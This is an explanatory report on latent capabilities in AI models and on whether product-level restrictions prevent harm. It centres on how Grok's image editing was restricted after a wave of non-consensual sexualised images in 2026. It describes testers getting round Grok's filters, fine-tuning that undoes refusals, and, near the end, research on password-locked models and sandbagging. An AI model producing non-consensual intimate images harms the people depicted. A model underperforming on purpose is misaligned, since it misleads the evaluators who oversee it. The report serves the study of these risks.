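# Latent capabilities in general-purpose AI models, and whether removing a feature from one interface prevents harm

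## What does it mean for a model to have a capability that a product does not offer?

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or generating computer code. Products built on these models usually offer only part of what the models can do. A translation app may run on a model that can also write software, and the maker of a photo app may remove an editing function without changing the model. This gap matters for safety because the product is usually easier to change than the model, but the ability to do harm lies in the model.

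### How developers make a general-purpose model

Nearly all current models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. An algorithm sets the weights during training. The network produces an output, the algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and the process repeats over a very large number of examples. The finished weights encode the model's capabilities, but they are not labelled by subject, so an engineer cannot look up the ones for chemistry and delete them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly.

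Developers first pre-train a model by exposing it to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has broad abilities but is not yet fit for most uses. Developers then adapt it in post-training, much of which is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They may give the model sample answers to imitate, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, often using people's judgments of which answers are better.

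Refusal training uses the same techniques to teach a model to decline certain requests. A developer might add examples in which the model politely declines to explain how to make a nerve agent. By then, the model may already have learned some of the chemistry in pre-training, and refusal training adjusts the weights that store it.

Developers turn a finished model into a product by joining it to other software. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

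### Four layers between the weights and the user

It helps to divide what lies between the weights and the user into four layers, starting from the inside.

1. Knowledge in the weights: whatever training has made the model able to do, whether or not it does so in ordinary use.
2. Trained behaviour: how the model responds by default, including which requests it declines. This is also in the weights. The first two layers differ in function and share the same numbers.
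3. Filters and system instructions: software and text that the operator puts around the model. A filter checks requests or outputs and blocks some of them. System instructions are text that the operator places ahead of the user's request to steer the response.
4. The interface and its features: an interface is one place where users meet the model, such as an app, a website, a reply bot on a social network, or an API (application programming interface, a connection through which other programs send requests). A feature is a function that a product offers there, such as an "edit image" button.

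A safeguard is any measure, at any layer, that stops or reduces harmful output.

Companies use similar schemes. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* sorts safeguards into those in the model, those in the platform's safety system, those in the application, and "positioning", which covers what people learn about the system's capabilities and limits. Microsoft treats the model as a single layer. Splitting that layer in two distinguishes a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but declines to use it, and much of the dispute over safeguards is about that difference. Microsoft also places system instructions in the application layer, so two apps can run on the same model behind the same filters and still behave differently. Its separate guidance for developers says that many applications typically share the model and the safety system. Changing either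 one therefore affects all of those applications, unlike changing the buttons in a single app.

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a colleague to a photo app and, without her consent, asks for a version of her in a bikini. The request passes inward through the layers, and "removing" the ability means something different at each.

The app's interface needs a place to upload a picture and a way to ask for an edit. Withdrawing the feature from the interface is quick and may completely remove the ability for this app's users, but it doesn't affect another app that sends requests to the same model.

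Next, the app attaches its system instructions, and filters check the request. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes several such checks. A language model first checks whether the request breaks policy, before anything reaches the image generator. A second model, trained for safety decisions, then monitors the text and pictures going into the generator and examines the finished image before the user sees it. Removing a feature at this layer means blocking the request or the finished picture, while the generator keeps the ability to make it. Because a filter checks each case separately, it can miss some harmful requests and stop some harmless ones. It also has no effect on a copy of the generator that somebody runs without it.

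If the request gets through, the model's trained behaviour determines whether it declines or complies. Removing the ability at this stage means training the model to decline. That training is stored in the weights, so it applies in every app that uses this version of the model and in every downloaded copy. Someone who can train the model further may be able to undo it.

The innermost layer is what the model has learned about bodies, clothes, light and faces. Removal here would mean that the model could not make the picture and nobody could easily restore the ability. This is by far the most demanding sense of "removal", and it is hard to achieve in this example because the harmful edit draws on ordinary skills. Clothing catalogues use pictures of people in swimwear, and portrait retouching tools have to keep faces recognisable. The edit would be acceptable if the colleague had consented,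 but the image does not show whether they did.

A company that announces it has "removed" a function could therefore mean any of these four things.

### Defining a latent capability by its cost

Saying that a capability is still in a model's weights requires a way to test for it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a behaviour as a capability when the model's average score stays significantly above a baseline across a range of questions and prompts, even when the wording changes slightly, which rules out lucky hits. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training.

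*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. For example, asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary would supply the skill.

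Neither definition counts an ability that a little further training would bring out, which is a serious omission when judging whether a harmful ability is gone. Both treat a model that needs one training example to perform a task the same as a model that needs a million. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of possession leaves out capabilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out, which users with fine-tuning access or the weights could exploit.

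The amount of data and computing power needed to produce a capability is a better criterion for whether a model already has it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes eliciting a capability that a model already has from teaching it a new one. Elicitation gets a model to show the best performance it is capable of. If the capability is latent, this may take very little data and computing power, and people with limited resources may manage it. Teaching has to add predictive structure that the model lacked. Before any elicitation or teaching, a model with a latent capability and a model without it may both fail the same test.

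That suggests a simple ratio:

R = (cost of bringing the capability out of this model) ÷ (cost of teaching it to a comparable model that lacks it)

Both costs are for reaching the same level of performance, and "comparable" means roughly the same size, design and general training. If R is near 1, the capability is absent, since the model has no head start. The capability is latent if the model does not do the task in ordinary use but R is far below 1, meaning that getting it to do the task costs far less than teaching the task to a comparable model that lacks the skill.

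Suppose two models each score 5% on a test of translation from a rare language. The first reaches 80% after fine-tuning on 200 sentence pairs. The second, whose training data contained none of the language, needs 20,000 pairs to reach 80%. For the first model, R is 200 ÷ 20,000, or 0.01, so its ability was latent, even though it scored no higher than the second model before fine-tuning. If the first model had needed 18,000 pairs, R would have been 0.9 and the ability would have been absent for practical purposes.

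### How researchers measure something like R

R is an aid to thinking, and researchers do not report it under that name, but several of their measures come close to it. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) covers methods for making a trained model lose chosen data or abilities. One test it describes is relearn time, the number of passes through the deleted data that the model needs to regain its old accuracy. Quick relearning suggests that the model kept much of the information. Relearn time corresponds to the numerator of R, and it can mislead on its own because any model can learn some things quickly.

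*UNO* (2025), a paper on unlearning in image generators, makes the missing comparison. It gives the same 50 training updates to an "unlearned" model and to a model trained from scratch without the data in question, then compares how often each produces the supposedly forgotten kind of image. With celebrity faces, every unlearned model recovered more than the model that had never seen the data, so the unlearned models had retained something. With handwritten digits, the unlearned models resisted relearning more than the model trained from scratch did. R instead compares the resources needed to reach the same level of recovery, and the digit result would correspond to an R above 1.

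The most careful accounting is in bits. Donoway and colleagues measure how much predictive information a model absorbs in fine-tuning, and call the quantity excess description length (EDL):

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Each ℓ is the model's surprisal at the correct answer to one training example, measured just before the model trains on it. Surprisal in bits is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigned to that answer, so a 50/50 guess on a yes/no question has a surprisal of 1 bit. L is the finished model's average surprisal on new examples, and n is the number of training examples. The subtraction removes the uncertainty that remains after training and leaves what the model learned during training.

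In another invented example, two models train on 1,000 yes/no questions. Both start by guessing, at 1 bit a question, and both finish at 0.1. The first drops to 0.1 after ten questions, so its total is 10 + 99 = 109 bits, and its EDL is 109 − 100 = 9. The second improves steadily over the whole set and averages 0.55 bits, so its EDL is 550 − 100 = 450. Measured in bits, the first model's R is 9 ÷ 450, or 0.02. Some of those first few bits may come only from learning the expected answer format, which Donoway and colleagues treat as distinct from acquiring a capability.

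Real gaps can be this wide. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead counts how many of the model's weights must be trained. R can differ depending on whether it is measured in examples, bits, computing time or money, so any figure for it needs a unit.

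A harder problem is that the comparison model often does not exist, and building one can cost as much as building the original. UNO reports no relearning result for ImageNet-1K, a large image collection, because training a generator from scratch was too expensive. The ratio's numerator is also only as good as the best elicitation method tried so far. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) cites numerous cases in which people brought out latent capabilities, sometimes long after a model's release. A finding that a capability is absent is therefore always provisional, while a successful elicitation that takes few resources is strong evidence that the capability is present.

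R is also relative, so it does not measure danger. Whether a harm is within somebody's reach depends on the absolute cost to that person. If teaching a skill costs $100 million (these figures are also invented), an R of 0.01 still leaves a cost of $1 million, which most people cannot pay. But if teaching it costs $50, anyone can add it over a weekend, even to a model that lacks it entirely.

### Who can reach a latent capability

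The effort needed to draw out a latent capability depends on the access route. An access route is a way of reaching the model, defined by what the user can send, see and change. The main routes are an app, an API, a fine-tuning service and downloaded weights. Two hundred training examples may be all that a user of a fine-tuning service needs, if the service accepts them, but somebody who can only press the buttons in an app has no way to use them. Somebody who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computers without the provider's interface and filters, so only the first two layers are left to stop them. A few thousand developers can thus have easy access to a latent capability even if millions of app users cannot reach it.

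Public debate tends to conflate these layers. After X, the social network, restricted image editing by its Grok model in January 2026, Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* objected that blocking prompts in some countries leaves the capability available, since an image made in one country can circulate in another within minutes. The article concludes that regulators should govern capabilities "at the model level". Yet it proposes that X apply the prompt limits to users worldwide, which is still a change at the third layer. That would cover many more people but leave the weights unchanged. It might be enough if nearly everyone who wants such images depends on X's service to make them, but it would do little if they can easily turn to another route or another model.

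So assessing any such restriction means asking which layer someone must change to stop the harm, and for which users that change stops it.

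## What happened when Grok's image editing was restricted on X?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, and in January 2026 it also owned the social network X. Grok can generate and edit pictures and video as well as text. After users had turned its editing tool on photos of women and children, X restricted the tool in several steps, while other interfaces to Grok's image generation stayed open. The company has since changed its name. According to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok AI's Creation Of Child Sexual*, SpaceX bought xAI in February and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October.

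### Six ways to reach Grok's image tools

The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), in a case that the Dutch anti-abuse foundation Offlimits brought against X and xAI, describes most of the interfaces:

- The reply bot. Anyone on X could tag the account @grok under a post and ask for an image. The bot replied in public, so the result appeared in the same thread.
- The edit button. A menu on any picture on X offered to edit it with Grok and sent the user on to the Grok app or website.
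- The Grok tab, a chat page inside X.
- The standalone Grok app for iPhones and Android phones.
- The website grok.com.
- xAI's API for outside developers.

Much less is known about the API than about the other five. *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reports that three teenagers allege someone made sexually explicit images of them with an app powered by xAI's model. If that is right, at least one product without Grok's name on it gave people access to the same kind of capability.

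The interfaces also differ in who sees the images. PetaPixel's *Elon Musk’s Grok App Restricts AI Image Editing Tool After Backlash* (2026) notes that the standalone app does not publish its images, although a "Share on X" button lets users post them. Outsiders can therefore count the images the reply bot makes, but not those people make in the app and keep to themselves.

### From the launch to the paywall

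According to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos*, an investigative report in May 2025 showed Grok's reply bot undressing people in photos on request and posting the results, and the bot afterwards began to decline such requests. X added the edit button at the end of the year, and the same kind of image reappeared. It is unclear whether the earlier refusals had stopped or had never covered the new tool.

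Musk announced Grok's new image editing feature on or around 29 December 2025. It was free, with daily limits (Bloomberg Government, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). Interest rose sharply after Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Users asked the bot to put women and children into bikinis or sexual poses, mostly with no sign that the person in the photo had agreed.

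xAI responded first with changes that concerned children. In the first days of January it acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes, as The Decoder's *Grok's image editing tool generated sexualized images of children* reports. Its lawyers later told Offlimits that on or around 4 January it had strengthened its protections against sexualised images of minors, partly with input filters that reject certain classes of request.

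On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X limited the reply bot's image functions to paying subscribers, regardless of what the image would show. According to a WIRED report reposted by SoylentNews, the bot refused even a request for a picture of a tree and pointed to a subscription page, but it still made sexualised edits for users with paid accounts. Journalists using a free account could not get images from Grok on X, but they could from the Grok app and website. Paul Bouchaud, lead researcher at the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, told WIRED that an unverified account had also been enough to make a sexually explicit video.

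According to Thubron's *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people*, free users could also still edit images on X itself, through its desktop site and mobile app. The paywall stopped them only when they asked the bot in a public reply.

The defendants in the Dutch case described the paywall as an end to anonymous use, since X holds subscribers' payment details. In *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026), Henry Ajder, a British deepfakes expert, said that people can easily give false information or use temporary payment methods. He added that identifying offenders afterwards places no "meaningful limitations" on the model. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photos users had altered, said that many of the accounts targeting her already had verified status. If so, the paywall would not have shut out those accounts,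 though it may well have shut out many casual users.

### The block on editing real people

On 14 January X announced a restriction based on content. Its safety account said it had stopped the Grok account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", for paying and non-paying users alike. Creating and editing other images through the account remained limited to paying users. X also promised a geoblock, which would use people's location to stop them from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing where the law forbids it. The geoblock covered the Grok account and Grok inside X.

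Musk set out the intended boundary in a post the same day, writing that, with adult content switched on, Grok is supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones (reproduced in Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). xAI therefore wanted to keep the model's ability to draw naked bodies and block one use of it, which requires the safeguards to detect whether a photo shows a real person. Of the four layers described earlier, the paywall changed the interface, while the block of 14 January worked through filters, as far as the company has described its methods. A group of US attorneys general went considerably further, asking that Grok be "no longer capable" of producing non-consensual intimate images, in the words of the Washington State Attorney General's Office.

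Musk also challenged users to break Grok's image moderation, and journalists soon reported that they had. The Verge tested Grok in the UK, where the geoblock applied. Grok refused the most direct requests, but free accounts could still use X's apps and the websites to undress women in photos or put them into sexual poses. The Hans India's *X Curbs Grok’s Bikini Edits on Real People* adds that an age check appeared only sometimes on the Grok website and required no proof. On 16 January The Guardian reported that it had made short videos in which real women, fully clothed in the source photos, stripped to bikinis, and that it had been able to post this material on X with no sign of moderation.

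Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* on 22 January that the reply bot now largely ignored requests to put people in bikinis, though it still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that the app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. This would fit Musk's stated policy if the people in the images were imaginary, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* cites reports that the standalone app was still undressing real people after 14 January.

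In a letter of 6 March to Offlimits, the companies' lawyers wrote that safeguards against images of real people in revealing clothes had applied worldwide to the reply bot, the Grok tab and grok.com since at least 20 January. The last column of this table is based on their letter, and the other two combine X's announcements with the journalists' reports.

| Interface | After the paywall (about 9 January) | After the announcement of 14 January | Safeguards that the lawyers date to 20 January |
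|---|---|---|---|
| Reply bot on X | Open to paying subscribers only | Closed to everyone for edits of real people into revealing clothing; otherwise subscribers only | Apply worldwide |
| Edit button on X | Open to free accounts | No mention in the announcement; UK tests with free accounts on X still produced sexualised edits | No mention |
| Grok tab in X | No reported change | Closed to images of real people in revealing clothing where the law forbids them | Apply worldwide |
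| Standalone app | Open to free accounts | Open | No mention |
| grok.com | Open to free accounts | Open | Apply worldwide |
| API | No reported change | No mention | No mention |

The judge in Amsterdam wrote that it was unclear why the measures apparently did not extend to the standalone app, the gap shown in the last column. This omission matters more because the edit button on X sends users to the app or the website, where the restriction on X may no longer apply.

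### Counting the images

Three groups estimated how many sexualised images the reply bot posted. Their estimates differ because the groups looked at different days and counted different things.

The earliest widely cited figure comes from deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who analysed 24 hours of images from the @Grok account in early January. She found that the account posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, which made up 85% of all its images. Over the same period, the five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because "sexually suggestive" is a broader category than "undressing", but the difference is more than eightyfold and would remain even after a large correction.

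The New York Times journalists got their total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up roughly fourteenfold from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The journalists ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images from the first week of January, one to identify images containing women and the other to classify images as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images Grok posted, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women, and called the estimate conservative.

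The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4,621,335 posts with images that the account made between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, as a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows. Scaling up gives

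12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4,621,335 ≈ 3.0 million images.

CCDH found a higher share than the newspaper partly because it included men and children. It also counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, in a sexual position, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

The same sample contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to 23,338. Because that estimate rests on only 101 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, not counting classification errors. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued as Grok AI Allegedly Generated Over 20,000 Sexualised* adds that CCDH could not tell whether the people shown had consented, whether the original photos were already sexualised, or whether an image was illegal. Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok. CCDH's finding does not strictly contradict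 him, because its category includes children in swimwear, but many people would find those pictures objectionable too.

Oh's figures imply about 7,900 images an hour of every kind, while the New York Times total averages roughly 20,000 an hour over nine days. The day she studied may have come before the peak, or her method may have missed some posts. Either way, the 6,700 figure is not a reliable average for the whole wave.

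### What fell, and what nobody counted

All these estimates cover the period up to the paywall, and there is much less evidence about what followed. Conger and colleagues state that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, but they give no figure for the days that followed. WIRED saw far fewer undressing edits in a public feed of Grok's images on 9 January. Bouchaud described the same kinds of requests and results, "just fewer than before". These accounts all report a fall, and they are very likely right because the paywall excluded most users from the reply bot, but the size of the fall is unknown.

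One official series spans the period, but it is a poor guide to the restrictions' effect. Oregon, which sued the companies in November, states that xAI and X together sent the US clearing house 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026 (reported in Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The January figure covers the peak of the wave as well as both restrictions. Reports also rise when a company searches more thoroughly, and the totals include all suspected child exploitation, not just Grok's images.

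Even a good count of the reply bot's output would not show how much the restrictions contributed to the fall. The paywall and the content block came within a week of each other. During that time, regulators opened investigations, press coverage turned hostile, and a trend that Musk's posts had helped start may have been fading anyway.

No one outside the company knows how many users moved to the app, the website or a rival tool. There is reason to think many did not. WIRED had found people making graphic sexual videos with the Grok app and website in the months before the wave, but the wave on X came only once editing was free, built into the social network and publicised by its owner. Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, said that earlier nudifying tools had never had Grok's distribution or ease of use. Someone joining in a popular joke may not install another app to continue it, but someone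 set on humiliating a particular woman probably would, and the wave had just shown a very large audience what Grok could do. Private use left no public trace before or after the paywall, so the figures from X cannot show how common each kind of user was.

However, posting an image publicly does additional harm, because a woman's colleagues and family can see it under her own photo. A restriction that stopped this would be worth having even if every user kept making such images privately. The reply bot both made and published images, so blocking it from making such edits removed the easiest way to do both at once. People could still post images they had made elsewhere, as The Guardian's test had shown, and the restriction did not delete existing images. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of apparent children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible in posts on X.

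### Tests from February to November

Evidence that Grok could still make the images kept emerging after the public wave had subsided. In early February, Reuters found that Grok produced sexualised images of people even when Reuters' testers warned that the subjects did not consent. On 6 March, the companies' lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject" any suggestion that Grok permitted non-consensual intimate imagery. On 9 March, Offlimits used Grok to make a video that placed a real person in a sexualised context.

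Offlimits said Grok had made the video without checking for consent, and the companies did not dispute this. The companies also argued that nobody can technically guarantee 100% compliance. The judge found this hard to reconcile with their claim that they had made such output impossible, and ruled against them on 26 March.

Both sides could be partly right about the technology. A filter that blocks 99 in 100 harmful requests will still let one through if a tester tries often enough. One successful test therefore proves that the ability is still accessible, but doesn't show how often ordinary users get the same result. Outsiders would need to know the share of harmful requests that succeed on each interface to judge that, and none of these tests measured it.

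In June, WIRED journalists reviewed hundreds of public links to images and videos on grok.com, and dozens led to sexualised material, some of it showing people who had not consented, according to Social Media Today. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that the subjects included celebrities and an American politician. Users had shared some of the links on X only days before. Social Media Today takes this as proof that Grok was still generating such images, but a working link proves only that the website still hosts an image, which someone could have made months earlier. The Reuters and Offlimits tests are better evidence of whether Grok was still generating them.

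Meanwhile, by 9 August xAI had released a new image model, Imagine Image 2.0, on the Grok website and in the mobile apps. Antipov (2026), in *Grok научился менять картинки почти без следов правки*, describes finer control over edits to existing pictures, details that stay the same from one edit to the next, and the use of several reference images at once. These are ordinary selling points for an image editor, but they would also make an abusive edit more convincing if the filters let it through. The new model also makes tests harder to compare over time, since a test in the autumn may have used different weights from one in January.

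Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, accusing the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. Virginia's investigators say they tested Grok shortly before the filing and that it sometimes blocked an edit and at other times carried out a substantially similar one. They add that Grok never prompted them to say whether an uploaded photo showed a real person or whether that person had agreed. These are one side's allegations, but they match what Offlimits reported in March.

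The company replied the same day, saying that the people responsible had deliberately worked around its safeguards and that it had promptly tightened those safeguards. It said that classifiers now screen every prompt before Grok generates an image, as well as every output, and that it reports offenders to the police. It gave no figures for how many harmful requests the classifiers catch or miss. As of early December, neither court had ruled on the states' claims.

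## Why do general-purpose models have abilities that nobody set out to build?

xAI would not have had to teach Grok to undress people in photos for Grok to be able to do it. Abilities like this can arise without anyone aiming for them. Broad training data contains harmful material along with the useful, models combine concepts that they learned separately, and a harmful skill is often a useful one with a different aim.

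### Broad training data

Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." A language model learns in pre-training by predicting what comes next in a text, and the training algorithm treats a cake recipe and a report on a security flaw the same way. Some understanding of how the flaw works makes the report easier to predict, so training tends to produce that understanding. Developers can leave out material they recognise as harmful, but much of the relevant material is also useful, such as toxicology textbooks that help doctors treat poisoning.

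How much of a skill comes from this stage? According to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", models learn nearly everything in pre-training, and post-training mostly brings it to the surface. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned this loose idea into a quantity:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the weights θ

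The length includes any training examples or changes to the weights that the program uses. A small value means the model needs little added information to do the task well.

Researchers compared untrained, pre-trained and post-trained versions of two small language models on school mathematics, translation and following instructions. Strong performance first became possible after pre-training, but reaching a model's best scores typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs achieved the same scores. A program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one picture, was sometimes enough for strong performance.

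These tasks were harmless, and developers want their models to do them. If harmful tasks follow the same pattern, the training that makes a model generally helpful also makes its unwanted abilities easier to elicit.

### Combining concepts

A model can also acquire an ability that none of its training examples show. In the photo-app example, the model can make a picture of the colleague in a bikini even if no such picture exists, because it can combine what it learned from separate photos.

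*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of combination in an experiment small enough to control fully. The researchers trained diffusion models, which make pictures by gradually removing noise, on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each. They then prompted the models for small blue circles, which were not in the training data, and used classifiers to check the colour and size of each result.

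Early in training, the models produced images close to what they had seen, with one property right and the other wrong. Ordinary requests began to work after about 8,000 training updates in some of the five runs, and never worked in the others. The researchers also tried adjusting the model's internal activity in the direction of "blue" or "small", and exaggerating the colour value in the request. Each method produced small blue circles in all five runs from about 6,000 updates. The models could therefore make the image before an ordinary request would produce it.

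In a further test, the researchers took a finished model's component for interpreting requests and put it into earlier versions of the same model. Ordinary requests then started working at about the same point in training as the other two methods did. This suggests that training after that point mostly taught the model to connect the request to an ability it already had.

The effect also appeared with photographs. The researchers trained a model on celebrity portraits, leaving out women wearing hats, and tested whether it could produce that combination. After 2 million updates, ordinary requests still failed, but adjusting the model's internal activity produced the pictures.

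Models can fail to combine concepts when the training data ties two of them together. Park and colleagues show that a leading image generator of the time produced a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. They reproduced the problem by removing the word "red" from captions of red triangles. Requests for blue triangles then produced purple and eventually red ones. When they removed the word from half the captions, ordinary requests failed in three of five runs, but exaggerating the colour in the request still worked.

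These results come from small models and a few simple concepts, and Park and colleagues call for more work on real data. In a later study, *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), researchers trained models on some of the 32 possible pairings of four shapes and eight colours, using 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images. Training on a wider variety of pairings helped the models produce unseen ones more than training on more images did. If that holds for large models, the breadth that makes a training collection valuable also makes unplanned combinations more likely.

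*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) describes a method that extracts reusable pieces from what a trained model has learned and recombines them to guide new images. The results support the view that the model already encodes combinations it has never seen, but only of familiar parts. This restriction may matter less for a large model, which has learned so many parts that a request that looks new may only require recombining them.

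Researchers know less about the mechanism. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025), forcing a small model to rely on local information improved its ability to combine concepts. Researchers don't yet know whether the same mechanism explains the behaviour of commercial-scale image models.

### One skill with two uses

Defenders and attackers look for flaws in software in mostly the same way. They read the code, work out which inputs its programmers failed to expect, and check whether those inputs cause trouble. A defender then writes a fix, while an attacker uses the flaw to break in. Training a model to be a better programmer can therefore make it a better attacker.

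Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, seems to have an ability that nobody set out to build. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026), Anthropic did not train it on such tasks, and the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Outsiders cannot inspect the training to confirm this. Even without training on security tasks, the model almost certainly encountered a good deal about security in the broad collection of text and code it learned from.

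In independent, controlled tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to attack and gave it network access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. The Decoder reports that the institute also expects such skills to help defenders. Anthropic launched a project to use the model to secure critical software.

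A developer who trained away a model's ability to find flaws in code would also lose much of its ability to fix them. But the overlap between harmful and useful abilities varies by subject. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent have far fewer legitimate uses than skill at reading code, so a developer could remove them while losing less that is useful.

### Why a test gives only a lower bound

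A model's score on a test of some skill is a lower bound on its ability. A model that scores 40% may reach 70% with a better prompt, more computing time or further training. The difference between the measured score and the score the best method would produce is called the elicitation gap.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much people can gain after the initial training is over. They expressed each gain as extra training compute, meaning the computing work that goes into training:

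compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to match the improved model without the enhancement. Toolformer, for example, was a model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on several kinds of question, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute, so Toolformer's gain was over 20.

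| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times higher |
| Generating 100 answers and selecting one with a second model | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | About 200 times higher |
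| Running the model as an agent that plans and retries | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times higher |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they have limited confidence in any single estimate. The gains apply to particular tasks, so a gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't make the whole model 20 times better. But the costs were very low. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, and 0.1% of that is $50,000.

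Part of such a gain can come from outside the model's weights. A search engine supplies facts that the model may never have learned, so its contribution is not a latent capability. It still adds to the risk, because a person misusing the model can use a search engine too. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which developers introduce protective measures below the level of capability they consider dangerous.

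At the other extreme, some improvements require changing very little of the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half the performance difference between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% takes thousands to tens of thousands of weights, a tiny fraction of a model with billions. It is hard to see how such a small change could contain the whole skill, so most of it must already have been in the model.

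### Testing elicitation on abilities hidden on purpose

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how much ability an elicitation method has missed. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by building "password-locked" models with a known hidden ability. They trained each model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the strong answers without the password.

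For tasks with long answers, such as writing code and solving math problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a full solution.

When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, performance often stayed well below the hidden level, however many demonstrations the researchers used. They also had the locked model generate its own answers and rewarded the correct ones. This worked only if some of its early answers were good enough to learn from, and it worked poorly on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak model. Both problems could arise with a dangerous ability that exceeds human skill, for which no expert could write the demonstrations.

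Password-locking may also make the problem too easy. In a small experiment, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later through fine-tuning, though the total was still small.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversarial test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they performed below their real ability on an evaluation. A second team had to find out which ones. It judged one of the five models correctly without training them, and two once it could train them.

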